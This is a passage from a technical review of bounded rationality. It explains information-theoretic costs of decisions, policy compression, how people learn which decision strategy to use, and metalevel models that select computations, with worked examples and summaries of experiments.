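One way to derive the cost of a decision is to treat deliberation as a search. The agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set. If an eighth of the options are in the set, this takes eight draws on average. The cost should depend only on the target's share of the options and rise as that share shrinks. Costs should also add up across stages. Narrowing the options to a half, and then to a quarter of that half, should have the same total cost as finding the eighth directly. Only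 a logarithm meets these conditions, because it turns multiplication into addition.

The agent then chooses P to make this quantity as large as possible:

F(P) = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) ln[ P(x) / Q(x) ]

Here U(x) is the utility of option x, and both sums run over all the options. The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far P departs from the agent's default, Q, and is zero if the agent keeps to that default. Each nat of divergence subtracts 1/α from the expected utility.

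The best policy is the default, reweighted by exponentiated utility:

P\*(x) = Q(x) e^(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) e^(αU(x))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why P\* is best, solve its definition for U(x), which gives U(x) = (1/α) ( ln[ P\*(x) / Q(x) ] + ln Z ). Putting this into the objective cancels Q and leaves

F(P) = (1/α) ln Z − (1/α) KL(P, P\*)

The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P equals P\*. So the agent does best with P\*, and its net value is then (1/α) ln Z.

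For example, suppose two options have utilities 1 and 0, the default is to pick each half the time, and each nat of information the agent uses reduces its utility by 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. Then α = ln 3, so the better option gets a weight of ½ × 3 and the worse one ½ × 1. The agent picks the better option three times in four.

| Chance of picking the better option | Expected utility | Information in nats | Charge | Net |
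|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the default) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Raising the probability of choosing the better option from 50% to 75% adds 0.25 to the expected utility and incurs a penalty of 0.12. Raising it from 75% to 100% adds another 0.25 but incurs a further penalty of 0.51, so the agent keeps making mistakes it could avoid. If the penalty were halved, the agent would choose the better option 90% of the time.

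The agent's choice depends on its default as well as on the trade-off between reward and bits. Suppose that by default it takes the worse option nine times in ten. At the original trade-off, the weights are 0.1 × 3 for the better option and 0.9 × 1 for the worse, so it picks the better option only one time in four.

An agent can behave this way without calculating any of these probabilities. It draws an option from its default, always accepts the better one, and accepts the worse one with probability one third. Otherwise it draws again. This gives the same three-in-four result after 1.5 draws on average. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is a form of satisficing. The average would still be 1.5 draws with a million options if half were worth 1 and half 0. An agent that insisted on the best option would have to inspect all million unless it could recognise the maximum when it saw it.

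### Where the default comes from

So far the default has been given in advance. Psychologists use a version of the model, called policy compression, in which the default comes from the agent's own behaviour. The agent meets situation s with probability P(s), and its policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in that situation. The cost is the mutual information between situation and action, called policy complexity. It is high if the agent does something different in each situation and zero if it behaves the same way in all of them.

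This cost follows from the previous one if the agent has a single default Q for every situation and can choose which. Let P(a) be how often the agent takes action a overall, averaged across situations. Since ln(π/Q) = ln(π/P) + ln(P/Q), the average charge splits in two:

average KL from the default = I(S; A) + KL(P, Q)

The first part, I(S; A), is the mutual information, and it doesn't depend on the default. The second part is zero only if Q equals P. So the default that requires the fewest bits is the agent's average policy, which depends on how often it encounters each situation.

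*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who could fit each treatment to the patient but saves effort by prescribing what works reasonably well for most people. As an invented illustration, suppose 60% of patients need drug A and 40% need drug B. A correct prescription is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each nat of information again subtracts 1/ln 3. The doctor's best policy is to prescribe A to 70% of patients. Those who need A get it 87.5% of the time, but those who need B get it only about 56% of the time. The net value is about 0.65, compared with 0.63 for a doctor whose default is split evenly between the drugs and 0.60 for one who always prescribes A.

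If 75% or more of the patients need A, the best policy is to prescribe it to everyone without looking at their notes. A default suits only the mix of patients it was based on. If the first doctor moves to a clinic where only 40% of patients need A and keeps the old policy, the share of correct prescriptions drops from 75% to 69%.

The economists Matějka and McKay had found the same formula for rationally inattentive choices between separate options. Maćkowiak and colleagues apply it to hiring. An employer who expects most applicants from one group to be good has a default that favours that group, so its members are more likely to be hired than equally able applicants from a group with a worse reputation. If these expectations are strong enough, the employer stops reading the applications.

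The best policy and the default depend on each other, so a standard method starts with any default that allows every action and updates the two alternately. The doctor's default share for A would go from 50% to 55%, then 59%, and eventually settle at 70%. But each update requires the doctor to know the value of every drug for every type of patient and to average over all the types.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that learns its default from experience. (This is the cognitive scientist Chris R. Sims, not the economist.) The program keeps a running average of its own actions and subtracts a penalty from its reward whenever it takes an action that is unusual for it. They tested it on simulated grids with holes or a cliff to avoid, and trained each copy on 20 layouts in turn. Copies with a higher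 penalty lost less reward when the layout changed, because less of their behaviour was specific to the old one, but they also got less reward after practising on the new layout.

*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) describes a related model with two neural networks. One learns a habit-like default, kept simple by a separate penalty on storage. The other pursues the current goal and is penalized for departing from the default. A recording study in mice provides some evidence of a similar signal in the brain. It found activity that resembled a response to unusual actions, regardless of their value.

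### Testing the theory on people

Ordinary models of learning also predict that people sometimes choose at random. Policy compression predicts more specifically that when people make mistakes, they tend to choose the action they take most often in other situations. Psychologists call this tendency to repeat an action perseveration.

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested this on 200 people online. Participants saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward. Lai and Gershman report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

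In one task, one of three images appeared 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. When participants pressed a wrong key for a rare image, they tended to press the common image's key, although both wrong keys were equally bad. The effect was small (0.25 for one rare image and 0.15 for the other).

Another task made the habit more useful. Two of the images each had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of those keys also earned a reward for the third image. Participants favoured the shared key over the equally good alternative (0.31 and 0.34), whereas a standard learning model predicts no preference between them. Participants earned much more reward (0.89) with slightly simpler policies (0.20) than in a version where each image had its own key.

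Lai and Gershman also cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity fell (0.50), and so did reward. Participants pressed the generally useful key more often for the one image where it was the wrong choice (0.32), but did not show the same increase for the less common key. People therefore relied more on their default when they had less time.

Other results fit less well. Most participants earned less than the best possible reward for the complexity of their policies, so something besides compression was causing errors. The results also didn't show which version of the model was right. Participants' policy complexity was moderately correlated across tasks (0.43 to 0.57), which could mean that people have a fixed capacity or that some put in more effort than others.

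Liu and colleagues ran four similar experiments to find how the cost depends on a policy's complexity. They had to separate this cost from the cost of time, because people with more complex policies also take longer to respond. Suppose a simple policy earns 0.5 per trial and takes half a second, while a complex one earns 0.7 and takes a second. With no pause between trials, the simple policy earns 1 per second and the complex one 0.7. With a two-second pause, the simple policy earns 0.20 per second and the complex one 0.23. So people should think more when the pauses are longer, even if thinking takes no effort.

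Participants used more complex policies with longer pauses, more images and higher rewards. But their policies were consistently simpler than the cost of time could explain. The researchers compared three models: one with no mental cost, one whose mental cost was proportional to policy complexity, as in rational inattention, and one whose mental cost could rise faster than proportionally. The table shows how well each model predicted data not used to fit it. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row.

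| What varied | Participants | No mental cost | Proportional cost | Cost that can rise faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 97 | −404 | 134 | 162 |
| 2, 4 or 6 images | 99 | −418 | −142 | −105 |
| 2, 6 or 7 images | 153 | −862 | −256 | −222 |
| Low or high reward | 119 | −520 | −276 | −149 |

The model with the accelerating cost fit the data best every time. This is evidence against the fixed cost per nat that makes the theory's formulas simple. It is somewhat weaker evidence than the effects of pauses, images and rewards, because the researchers registered their predictions of those effects in advance but fitted the cost models afterwards.

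The model also clearly failed to fit the low-reward condition of the reward experiment. In that condition, the right key paid at most a thousandth of a cent more than a wrong one, so a participant who cared only about money should have ignored the images. Participants still attended to them. To fit this behaviour, Liu and colleagues assumed that a correct answer felt worth 75% as much as in the high-reward condition, where it could pay 2.5 cents, an assumption they call ad hoc. People may like being right, in which case the money on offer is a poor measure of the reward they weigh against effort.

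### What bits leave out

Economists have found similar problems with using mutual information as the cost. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) discusses an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which participants responded less to incentives than mutual information predicts. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants could learn from a peer's guess. When the peer had a weaker incentive to be accurate, participants were less attentive themselves, although they should have been more attentive to compensate. This contradicts a wide class of information costs that includes mutual information.

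A more basic problem is that equal numbers of bits can take very different amounts of work. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention experiments in which people judge how many balls of each colour are on a screen. Telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but if both possibilities are equally likely, each judgement takes one bit. Likewise, the answer to whether a 100-digit number is prime contains at most one bit of information, however long the calculation takes.

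An action can also reveal less information than the agent needed to choose it. Suppose someone must press a button if two coins landed the same way up. Whether they press it reveals one bit, but they had to look at both coins, which takes two bits. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) proposes adding a second charge for the information that the action doesn't reveal.

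Policy complexity doesn't count thinking that has no effect on the action. In type 2 of the two-task example, an agent that thinks first always takes B anyway, so its action contains no information about B's payoff. Its policy complexity is therefore zero, even though it lost a point by thinking. The measure also doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so an agent can't use it to decide which computation to do next or when to stop.

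A decision's cost in bits also doesn't always match the time it takes. Wu and Sims assume that reaction time rises in proportion to the KL divergence from the default, and Lai and Gershman found that participants with more complex policies responded more slowly. But in the search model of Ortega and colleagues, the cost grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. Going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 therefore adds the same cost as going from one to two, although an agent that draws options one at a time would take a thousand times as long over the extra draws.

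Researchers can apply a cost measured in bits to behaviour without knowing the steps behind it. They still have to infer how much weight to give each bit, usually from the choices they want to explain. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines this weight as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information and estimates it from choices. If people also make mistakes for other reasons, such as boredom or a slip of the finger, the estimate can be too high.

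The measure in bits also leaves out the effort of finding the policy. Liu and colleagues assume that people use the best policy at whatever complexity they choose, without explaining how they find it. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) point out that the standard theory also assumes people know every available action. In their model, the agent considers only a few actions and compresses its policy over those. With four actions, for example, the policy can use at most two bits. Finding the best shortlist for each task would take far too much computation, so they suggest that agents learn rules of thumb for choosing shortlists over longer periods and reuse those rules in new tasks.

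## How people learn which strategy to use, since 2006

Someone choosing between two investments could use take-the-best and pick the one that scores higher on the most reliable attribute that separates them. They could also use weighted adding, multiplying each attribute by its reliability, adding up the results and picking the option with the higher total. Take-the-best is faster, but which strategy leads to better choices depends on the environment, so a person who knows both has to learn when each one works better.

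In 1978, the psychologists Beach and Mitchell proposed that people compare the costs and benefits of each strategy before they pick one. But a full comparison usually takes longer than simply running the most accurate strategy, and it leads back to the regress objection. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, offered a theory in which people learn from results instead. (SSL stands for strategy selection learning.)

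### Learning from wins and losses

In this theory, the learner has a running score for each strategy and picks each one with a probability equal to its share of the total:

p(i) = q(i) / Σ q(j)

Here q(i) is the score of strategy i, and the sum runs over all the strategies. After each decision, the learner adds the payoff to the score of the strategy they used, or subtracts the loss. The starting scores represent earlier experience. High starting scores make learning slower, because each payoff changes the shares less.

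In Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, participants made 168 choices between two investments with five attributes each, and received feedback. Take-the-best was the right strategy for one group, and weighted adding was right for the other. The right strategy won 92% of the time and the wrong one 58%. People tend to prefer weighted adding at first. Over the experiment, the first group's choices matched take-the-best more often, and the second group's matched it less often.

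A worked example shows how the theory produces such a curve. Suppose a learner in the first group gains a point for each win and loses one for each loss. She starts with 18 points, of which 59% belong to weighted adding. If her results always match their averages, she uses take-the-best 41% of the time at first, 58% after 24 choices, 77% after 84 and 86% after 168. If the environment then switches to favour weighted adding, she needs about 560 more choices before she again uses each strategy half the time, because the old points never expire.

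The starting values in this example are averages that Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, estimated from an earlier experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks. Their 24 participants predicted which of two shares would do better, paying a penny for each attribute they looked at and earning seven pence for a right answer. Someone who bought all six attributes could keep at most a penny, while someone who guessed would make 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who had worked out the costs and benefits would have bought very little information from the start. Yet Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 initially preferred weighted adding. Newell and colleagues judged that, by the end of the experiment, 11 participants were most likely using take-the-best and 9 were using a strategy like weighted adding. Rieskamp also used the theory to explain why participants in another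 study adapted so slowly when their environment changed.

Researchers have to infer strategies from people's choices. In *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013) treat behaviour as a mixture, in which a person uses each strategy with some probability. A researcher can always improve the fit of such a model by adding another strategy, even one the person never used, a problem they call strategy sprawl.

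They control this with the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two models, averaged over all the values each model's parameters could take. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible outcomes, so it scores worse than a simpler model unless the simpler one fits the data poorly. For example, suppose take-the-best and another strategy disagree on ten decisions, and people slip up 5% of the time. If someone follows take-the-best all ten times, the Bayes factor is about ten to one in favour of pure take-the-best over a mixture of the two strategies in any proportion. If they follow it only seven times, it is about ten to one in favour of the mixture.

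A mixture gives the proportions but doesn't explain why someone used one strategy on this problem and another on the next. SSL doesn't explain this either, because it has a single score per strategy for the whole environment. It also has no rule for setting the starting scores in a new environment based on what a person learned in an earlier one. Researchers estimate those scores separately for each environment, so the model in effect learns each one from scratch.

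### Predicting what a strategy will bring

People can switch strategy from one problem to the next without feedback. In a 1988 experiment by Payne, Bettman and Johnson, participants chose between gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit. In some problems one outcome was far more probable than the others, and in the rest all the outcomes were about equally likely. Participants focused more on the most probable outcome when time was limited and when that outcome was much more probable than the others, even though the four kinds of problem came in random order.

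Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), explain this with a learner that predicts how well each strategy will do on the problem in front of it. The learner first notes some easily visible features of the problem, such as the number of options or the highest probability. It then estimates the value of each strategy s:

V(s) = R(s) − γ T(s)

R(s) is the reward the learner expects from strategy s, and T(s) is the time it expects the strategy to take. In the simplest version, each is a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for every strategy. The learner estimates γ, the value of a second, from the reward per second it has been earning. Thinking slowly therefore loses more reward in a rich environment.

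After each problem, the learner compares the actual reward and time with its predictions and updates the weights by Bayesian inference. It also has to explore, since a strategy that looks poor may only be unfamiliar. To do this, it draws one plausible set of weights at random from its current beliefs, acts as if they were true, and draws again for the next problem. (The bounded traveller in the airline experiment did something similar with a single guess about each airline.)

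Finding the weights is the slow part of learning. Once the learner has them, it can choose a strategy with a few multiplications and additions, even for a new problem. Lieder and Griffiths trained the model on random gambles and then simulated the 1988 experiment. The model used quick, selective strategies about 30 percentage points more often under time pressure, and about 44 points more often when one outcome was dominant. People's choices of strategy shifted in the same direction in both cases.

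### Four experiments

Their first experiment used two methods of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort builds short sorted lists and combines them into longer ones. Going by step times the researchers measured in 200 other people, sorting a reversed list of 64 numbers takes roughly 17 minutes with cocktail sort and 7 with merge sort. If only one number is out of place, cocktail sort takes about a minute and merge sort still takes about 7.

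A hundred participants practised both methods on lists of up to 32 numbers. They then picked a method for each of 18 new lists, some almost twice as long, knowing they would have to sort one of them. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster. For nearly sorted lists, where it was slower, they chose it for 30% of the long ones and 27% of the short ones.

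Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so learners that track only averages, such as SSL and a similar model, wrongly favored it for the reversed lists too. Of the participants, 83% chose merge sort more often where it was better, compared with 70.5% of the simulated learners in the feature-based model. The best alternative model, which learns a preference for each category of problem, reached 59%, but only after the researchers gave it categories designed for this experiment.

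The result rules out learning by averages, but it isn't clear that participants learned from their practice times. They had followed each method step by step, so some may have worked out that swapping neighbouring items is a slow way to reverse a list.

The second experiment tested whether people learn to think less when thinking isn't worthwhile. In three four-minute blocks, 100 participants saw gambles and could choose one, skip the problem, or first click on boxes to reveal the possible payoffs. The screen showed the range of payoffs for each problem. In a quarter of the problems, participants won about 1,000 points whatever they chose, and in another quarter they lost about 1,000. In the rest, they could win or lose up to 1,000 points in some problems and up to 10 in others.

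The best policy was to choose at random when all the payoffs were good and skip everything else, even gambles worth up to 1,000 points. If each response takes a second, someone who follows this policy earns about 1,000 points every four seconds. Spending ten seconds thinking would therefore mean giving up about 2,500 points, more than any gamble could yield.

Participants looked at payoffs in 37% of problems in the first block and 19% in the last. Their points per second rose by one standard deviation, while their average reward per decision did not change significantly. They still looked at payoffs far too often, since the best policy is never to look at them.

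They might also have been getting bored, so the third experiment reversed the incentives. It had 144 participants, after the researchers excluded 57 who failed an attention check. For the first five minutes, half the games had high stakes (up to 100 points either way) and half had low stakes (up to 10). Then the high-stakes games disappeared. In most of the remaining games, players lost at least 90 points whatever they did, so they could win points only in the low-stakes games.

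Players now learned to think more about the low-stakes games. Over the last three blocks, the share of these games in which they looked at any payoffs rose from 49% to 59%, and the average number of payoffs they looked at rose from 5.0 to 6.4. In the hopeless games, the average fell from about 3.0 to 2.5. These changes were small, but boredom can't explain why they went in opposite directions.

Players also lost points more slowly by the end. Lieder and Griffiths attribute this to better decisions, and the average win in low-stakes games did rise from 1.93 to 2.42 points. But players couldn't skip the hopeless games, so playing more slowly would have reduced their losses per minute even if their choices had not improved.

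In the fourth experiment, 100 participants each made 100 decisions about which of two companies should get a loan. Take-the-best and weighted adding always gave different answers, and each was right on half of the problems. A person who always used the same strategy, or a learner that tracked only average success, would therefore be right half the time. Participants' choices matched the appropriate strategy 76% of the time, rising from 70% in the first ten decisions to 80% in the last ten.

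This looks like strong evidence that people match strategies to problems, but Lieder and Griffiths caution that a single strategy outside their list might work on both kinds. One candidate is multiplying the odds, as in the two-film example. In the problems where take-the-best was right, one attribute was at least 83% reliable and the others at most 63%. The strong attribute favours its company by at least 4.9 to 1, while even five weak ones together favour the other by at most 4.7 to 1. Multiplying the odds therefore always picks the same company as take-the-best on these problems, and it often picks the same one as weighted adding on the rest.

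Participants improved only on the problems where take-the-best was right. They may have learned when to use it, or learned to give strong attributes more weight.

### What the learning curves show

SSL fit Rieskamp and Otto's data better than the feature-based model did, with less than half the average squared error. Within each of their environments, all the problems favoured the same strategy, so features added little. Lieder and Griffiths point out that these comparisons assume people know only two strategies, which is unlikely.

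The model has also been applied to how children learn to add over years. Young children often count out both numbers on their fingers. Later they count on from the larger number, and eventually they mostly remember the answer. The model reproduced these overlapping shifts in 200 simulated children, who each solved 1,000 small sums.

The researchers removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows whether each reduced model could still match what people did.

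| Part removed | Sorting | Learning to think less | Learning to think more | Children's addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the problem | No | Yes | No | No |
| Choosing by reward minus the cost of time | No | No | No | No |
| Exploration | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separate predictions of reward and time | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Penalizing time was necessary in every column. Features were necessary in all but one, and also in the loan experiment. The case for separate predictions of speed and accuracy is weaker, and Lieder and Griffiths say it may depend on other assumptions in the model. They suggest testing it directly by training people until they balance speed and accuracy well, then making only one of the two less valuable. A learner with separate predictions could adjust at once, while one that had stored only the combined value would have to relearn it.

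Within minutes, people in the four experiments adjusted how much they thought. The experiments provide less evidence about learning across environments, because none tested whether people learned faster in a second one. In the loan experiment, 73% of participants were right on the first problem, before any feedback. They may have brought useful habits from elsewhere, but the experiment couldn't show how they had acquired them.

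The researchers also have to give the model its strategies and features in advance. The model learns when to use each strategy but can't invent new ones, so in the addition simulations the researchers added the two faster ways of counting after 90 and 95 problems. They chose those points because children in an earlier study had taken about that long to discover these strategies.

### Learning how hard to concentrate

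A person can also choose how much effort to put into a strategy. Psychologists study this with the Stroop task, in which participants see a word such as "red" printed in green and name the colour of the print. People read the word automatically, so they need to suppress that response to name the colour. The ability to override automatic responses is called cognitive control, and using it takes effort.

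*Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues, 2018) extended the feature-based model to this kind of choice. Its learner predicts the value of each possible amount of control from the features of the situation, the amount itself and products of the two. The products allow the same amount of control to be worth more in some situations than in others.

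For example, suppose control can range from 0 to 1, and using an amount c reduces the reward by c². Through practice, the learner finds that control adds 0.4c to the reward for ordinary words, and another 1.2c for words in a colour that earns a bonus. It does best with c = 0.2 for ordinary words and c = 0.8 for words in a bonus colour. If a new word appears in a bonus colour, the learner immediately uses 0.8, because it learned about the colour rather than the particular word.

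Lieder and colleagues compared the model with five experiments, one on visual attention and four on ignoring distractions. The model reproduced the main effects of learning, including transfer to new stimuli, and explained them significantly better than two simpler models. One learned a separate association between each stimulus and an amount of control. The other repeated its last choice if it had worked and changed it otherwise.

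### How many ways of thinking to have

Even if people can learn when to use each strategy, having more strategies makes it harder to choose between them. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, found that the best number of thinking systems for an agent depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to decide which system to use.

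An invented example shows both effects. Suppose the ideal thinking time for a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds, and the agent's loss is the square of the difference between the ideal time and the time it takes. With one setting, the best choice is 6 seconds, and the average loss is 12. With two settings, at 3 and 9 seconds, the average loss falls to 3, and with three it is about 1.3. If having to choose among settings adds a loss of 2.5 for each setting beyond the first, the totals are 12, 5.5 and about 6.3, so two settings are best.

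If ideal times range only from 0 to 6 seconds, one setting gives a total of 3 and two give 3.25, so the agent should have just one. If the range stays at 12 seconds but the penalty for each extra setting is only 0.5, the best number is four.

Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, error-prone System 1 and a slower, more accurate System 2. Milli and colleagues found that, under a plausible range of conditions, the best design has two such systems, one that doesn't deliberate and one that deliberates to be more accurate. Having two systems could therefore be a good compromise between flexibility and the effort of choosing which one to use, although the finding doesn't establish that the mind is divided this way.

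### Adding some fresh thought

A learner that relies only on stored values has trouble when there are too many strategies to try. In *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2025) propose that people combine what they have learned about strategies with a limited amount of new evaluation, and adjust that amount to the situation. For instance, someone could use past results to pick a few promising strategies and then briefly imagine how each would work now.

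They tested this with a video game in which players cross a grid of moving coloured tiles while obeying complicated rules about the order of colours. Players quickly found ways to simplify the game, such as stepping only on red tiles, and adapted when the environment changed to favour a different strategy. The combined account fitted their behaviour better than an account based on learning from experience alone.

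Evaluating a strategy takes time, so this proposal brings back the question of how much evaluation is worthwhile, which doesn't arise when the values are purely learned. But it can help explain how people assess a strategy before they have any results from it. For example, a player who thinks of stepping only on red tiles can imagine a few moves and see whether red tiles lead anywhere. How the player came up with that rule is a separate problem, which researchers have approached by building strategies out of single computations and by training networks to discover them.

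## Strategies assembled from single computations, since 2012

Researchers had to think of the strategies take-the-best, weighted adding and satisficing before they could test whether people use them. Since 2012, they have also started from single computations, such as looking up one payoff, and calculated which computation an agent should perform at each point. The resulting sequence of computations is the agent's strategy.

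### The metalevel decision process

To do this calculation, researchers need a precise description of thinking as a series of choices. Hay and colleagues gave one in 2012, called a metalevel decision process. It has four parts:

- The states are the beliefs b that the agent can hold.
- The actions are the computations c, plus one special action, ⊥, which means "stop thinking and act".
- The transition probabilities T(b, c, b′) give the chance that computation c changes belief b into belief b′.
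- The reward for a computation is minus its cost. The reward for stopping is the expected reward of the action that looks best at that point.

A cognitive policy specifies, for every belief, which computation to perform or whether to stop. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) also allows policies that choose between computations at random, with set probabilities.

Oh and Gobet explain that planning needs this machinery because the value of exploring one branch of a plan depends on which other branches the person explores later. Choosing between ready-made strategies doesn't need it, since the strategy a person picks for one problem has no effect on the next problem.

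Let Q(b, c) be the total reward the agent can expect if it believes b, performs c and then continues as well as possible:

Q(b, c) = −cost(c) + Σ T(b, c, b′) max Q(b′, c′)

The sum runs over every belief b′ that c could lead to, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do next, including stopping. Subtracting the reward for stopping immediately gives Russell and Wefald's value of computation.

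The agent can find the best policy by working backwards, a method called backward induction. In the earlier example, option A is worth 7, option B is the sum of two hidden parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 4, and each look reduces the payoff by 0.05. Each part can be unseen, seen to be 0 or seen to be 4, so there are nine possible beliefs.

Once the agent has seen both parts, it gets 8 if both are 4 and otherwise takes A for 7. One step earlier, if the agent has seen a single 4, looking again is worth the average of 8 and 7, minus 0.05, or 7.45, which is more than the 7 it gets by stopping. If it has seen a 0, B can't be worth more than 4, so the agent should stop and take A. The first look is therefore worth the average of 7.45 and 7, minus 0.05, or 7.175. This is also more than 7, so the agent should look, although the one-step formula implies that it shouldn't.

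The optimal policy can be calculated this way only when there are few possible beliefs. *Learning to select computations* includes a test on branching trees of future states, where each state has a reward of 1 or −1 that the agent can look up. A tree with 7 rewards has 3⁷, or 2,187, possible beliefs. Adding a level gives 15 rewards and about 14 million beliefs, and adding another gives 31 rewards and about 600 trillion. The researchers found the optimal policy for the first two sizes. They didn't attempt larger trees, because the calculation would have taken far more than six hours.

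### Learning what a computation is worth

When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 games to 2.5, it evaluated 200 million positions a second and Kasparov evaluated about three. *Learning to select computations* takes this as a sign of how selectively people think. It suggests that people learn to predict the value of a thought from features of the task and of their current beliefs, and it presents an algorithm that learns in a similar way.

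The exact value of a computation is hard to calculate, but it is easier to find limits for the benefit. An agent that performs a computation and then continues as well as possible should gain at least as much, before costs, as one that acts straight afterwards. It can't gain more than an agent that learns everything. The algorithm estimates the value with a weighted mixture of such quantities:

estimated VOC(c, b) = w₁ VOI₁(c, b) + w₂ VPI(b) + w₃ VPI_sub(c, b) − w₄ cost(c)

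- VOI₁ is the expected gain from performing c and then acting.
- VPI is the expected gain from learning everything.
- VPI_sub is the expected gain from learning everything relevant to the option or plan that c is about.
- The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight w₄ is at least 1, because the agent may have to pay for further computations after c.

In the example with two hidden parts, VOI₁ for the first look is 0, while VPI and VPI_sub are both 0.25. If w₁ and w₄ are 1 and the other weights are 0, the estimate is −0.05, the same as the one-step formula gives. If instead w₂ is 1 and w₄ is 1.5, the average number of looks in the best plan, the estimate is 0.175, which is exactly right in this case. Estimates usually won't be exact, but the agent only needs them to rank the computations correctly and become negative when it should stop.

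To learn the weights, the algorithm tests a set of them on a thousand or more simulated problems, records the average reward after costs, and uses the results so far to pick a promising set to try next. This search is the slow part of learning. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the agent only has to calculate the features.

In the first benchmark, the agent had to decide when to stop simulating and predict which of two things would happen. It could run up to 29 simulations, and it earned 1 for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one. The learned policy scored at most 5.19% less than the optimal policy and, on average, 20.3% more than the one-step rule.

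The researchers also calculated which weights best reproduced the true value of a simulation. When each simulation had a cost of 0.1, the best weights gave the one-step formula. When the cost was 0.001, they were 0.76 for perfect information, 0.46 for the one-step gain, and 4.5 for the cost. Looking only one step ahead is safe for an agent that expects to run just one more simulation, but not for one whose simulations have a low cost.

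The other two benchmarks were choosing among two to five options with unknown success rates, and planning in trees of up to seven levels. The table shows the average net reward, measured per step of the plan in the planning benchmark.

| Policy | Choosing between options | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Blinkered (adapted for planning) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
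| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned policy reached 99.1% of the optimum for choosing between options, and 98.4% for the two sizes of tree where the optimum was known. A general-purpose neural network scored only 0.58 on the first of these tasks, after training on more than five times as many problems. (Researchers have since trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to learn policies of this kind.)

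These scores leave out the time the agent spends calculating the features. To check whether that matters, the researchers simulated an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits. The manager starts with an estimated 10% chance of a hit for each city and can run slow weather simulations, one city at a time.

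At 10%, staying put has an expected loss of 2, so the manager would evacuate. The one-step rule fails here, as it did in the example with two hidden parts, because staying becomes better only after two simulations without serious damage, which lower the estimate to about 3.3%.

The learned policy took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose each simulation, and a simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when the researchers assumed that each choice took 3.6 seconds, the manager ran at most one fewer simulation and still did better than with simulations spread evenly over the cities. The advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10. Like Russell and Subramanian's theorem, the comparison leaves out the computation spent on training, which is worthwhile only if the manager uses the weights many times.

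The method has two main limits. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The agent also needs an accurate model of its own computations, including how each one will change its beliefs and what resources it will use.

### Rediscovering take-the-best

*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) used this algorithm to find good strategies for choosing between gambles. Participants saw a table of six gambles and four possible outcomes, which showed each outcome's probability but hid all 24 payoffs. They could click on a payoff to reveal it for a fee. Each click stands for one computation whose price the researchers know.

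The researchers created 50 environments with different stakes, fees and outcome probabilities. For each one, they calculated a near-optimal policy and tested about 47 people (2,368 in total). A program then grouped the click patterns of the policies and the people by similarity.

Two groups matched familiar strategies. In take-the-best, the player looks only at the payoffs for the most probable outcome. In weighted adding, the player looks at nearly everything. Two other groups were new:

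- In the first, the player looks at payoffs for the most probable outcome and stops at the first one that is high enough. Krueger and colleagues call this SAT-TTB, because it combines satisficing with take-the-best.
- In the second, SAT-TTB+, the player looks at some or all of those payoffs and then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

An invented example shows where "high enough" comes from. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 0.8, and every payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the best payoff found so far for that outcome is x, checking one more gamble adds 0.8 × (100 − x)² / 200 to the expected reward. The player should stop once x is above 84 if the fee is 1, or above 68 if the fee is 4. In this example, the fee, the stakes and the probabilities determine the aspiration level, which Simon thought people find by adjusting it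 as they go.

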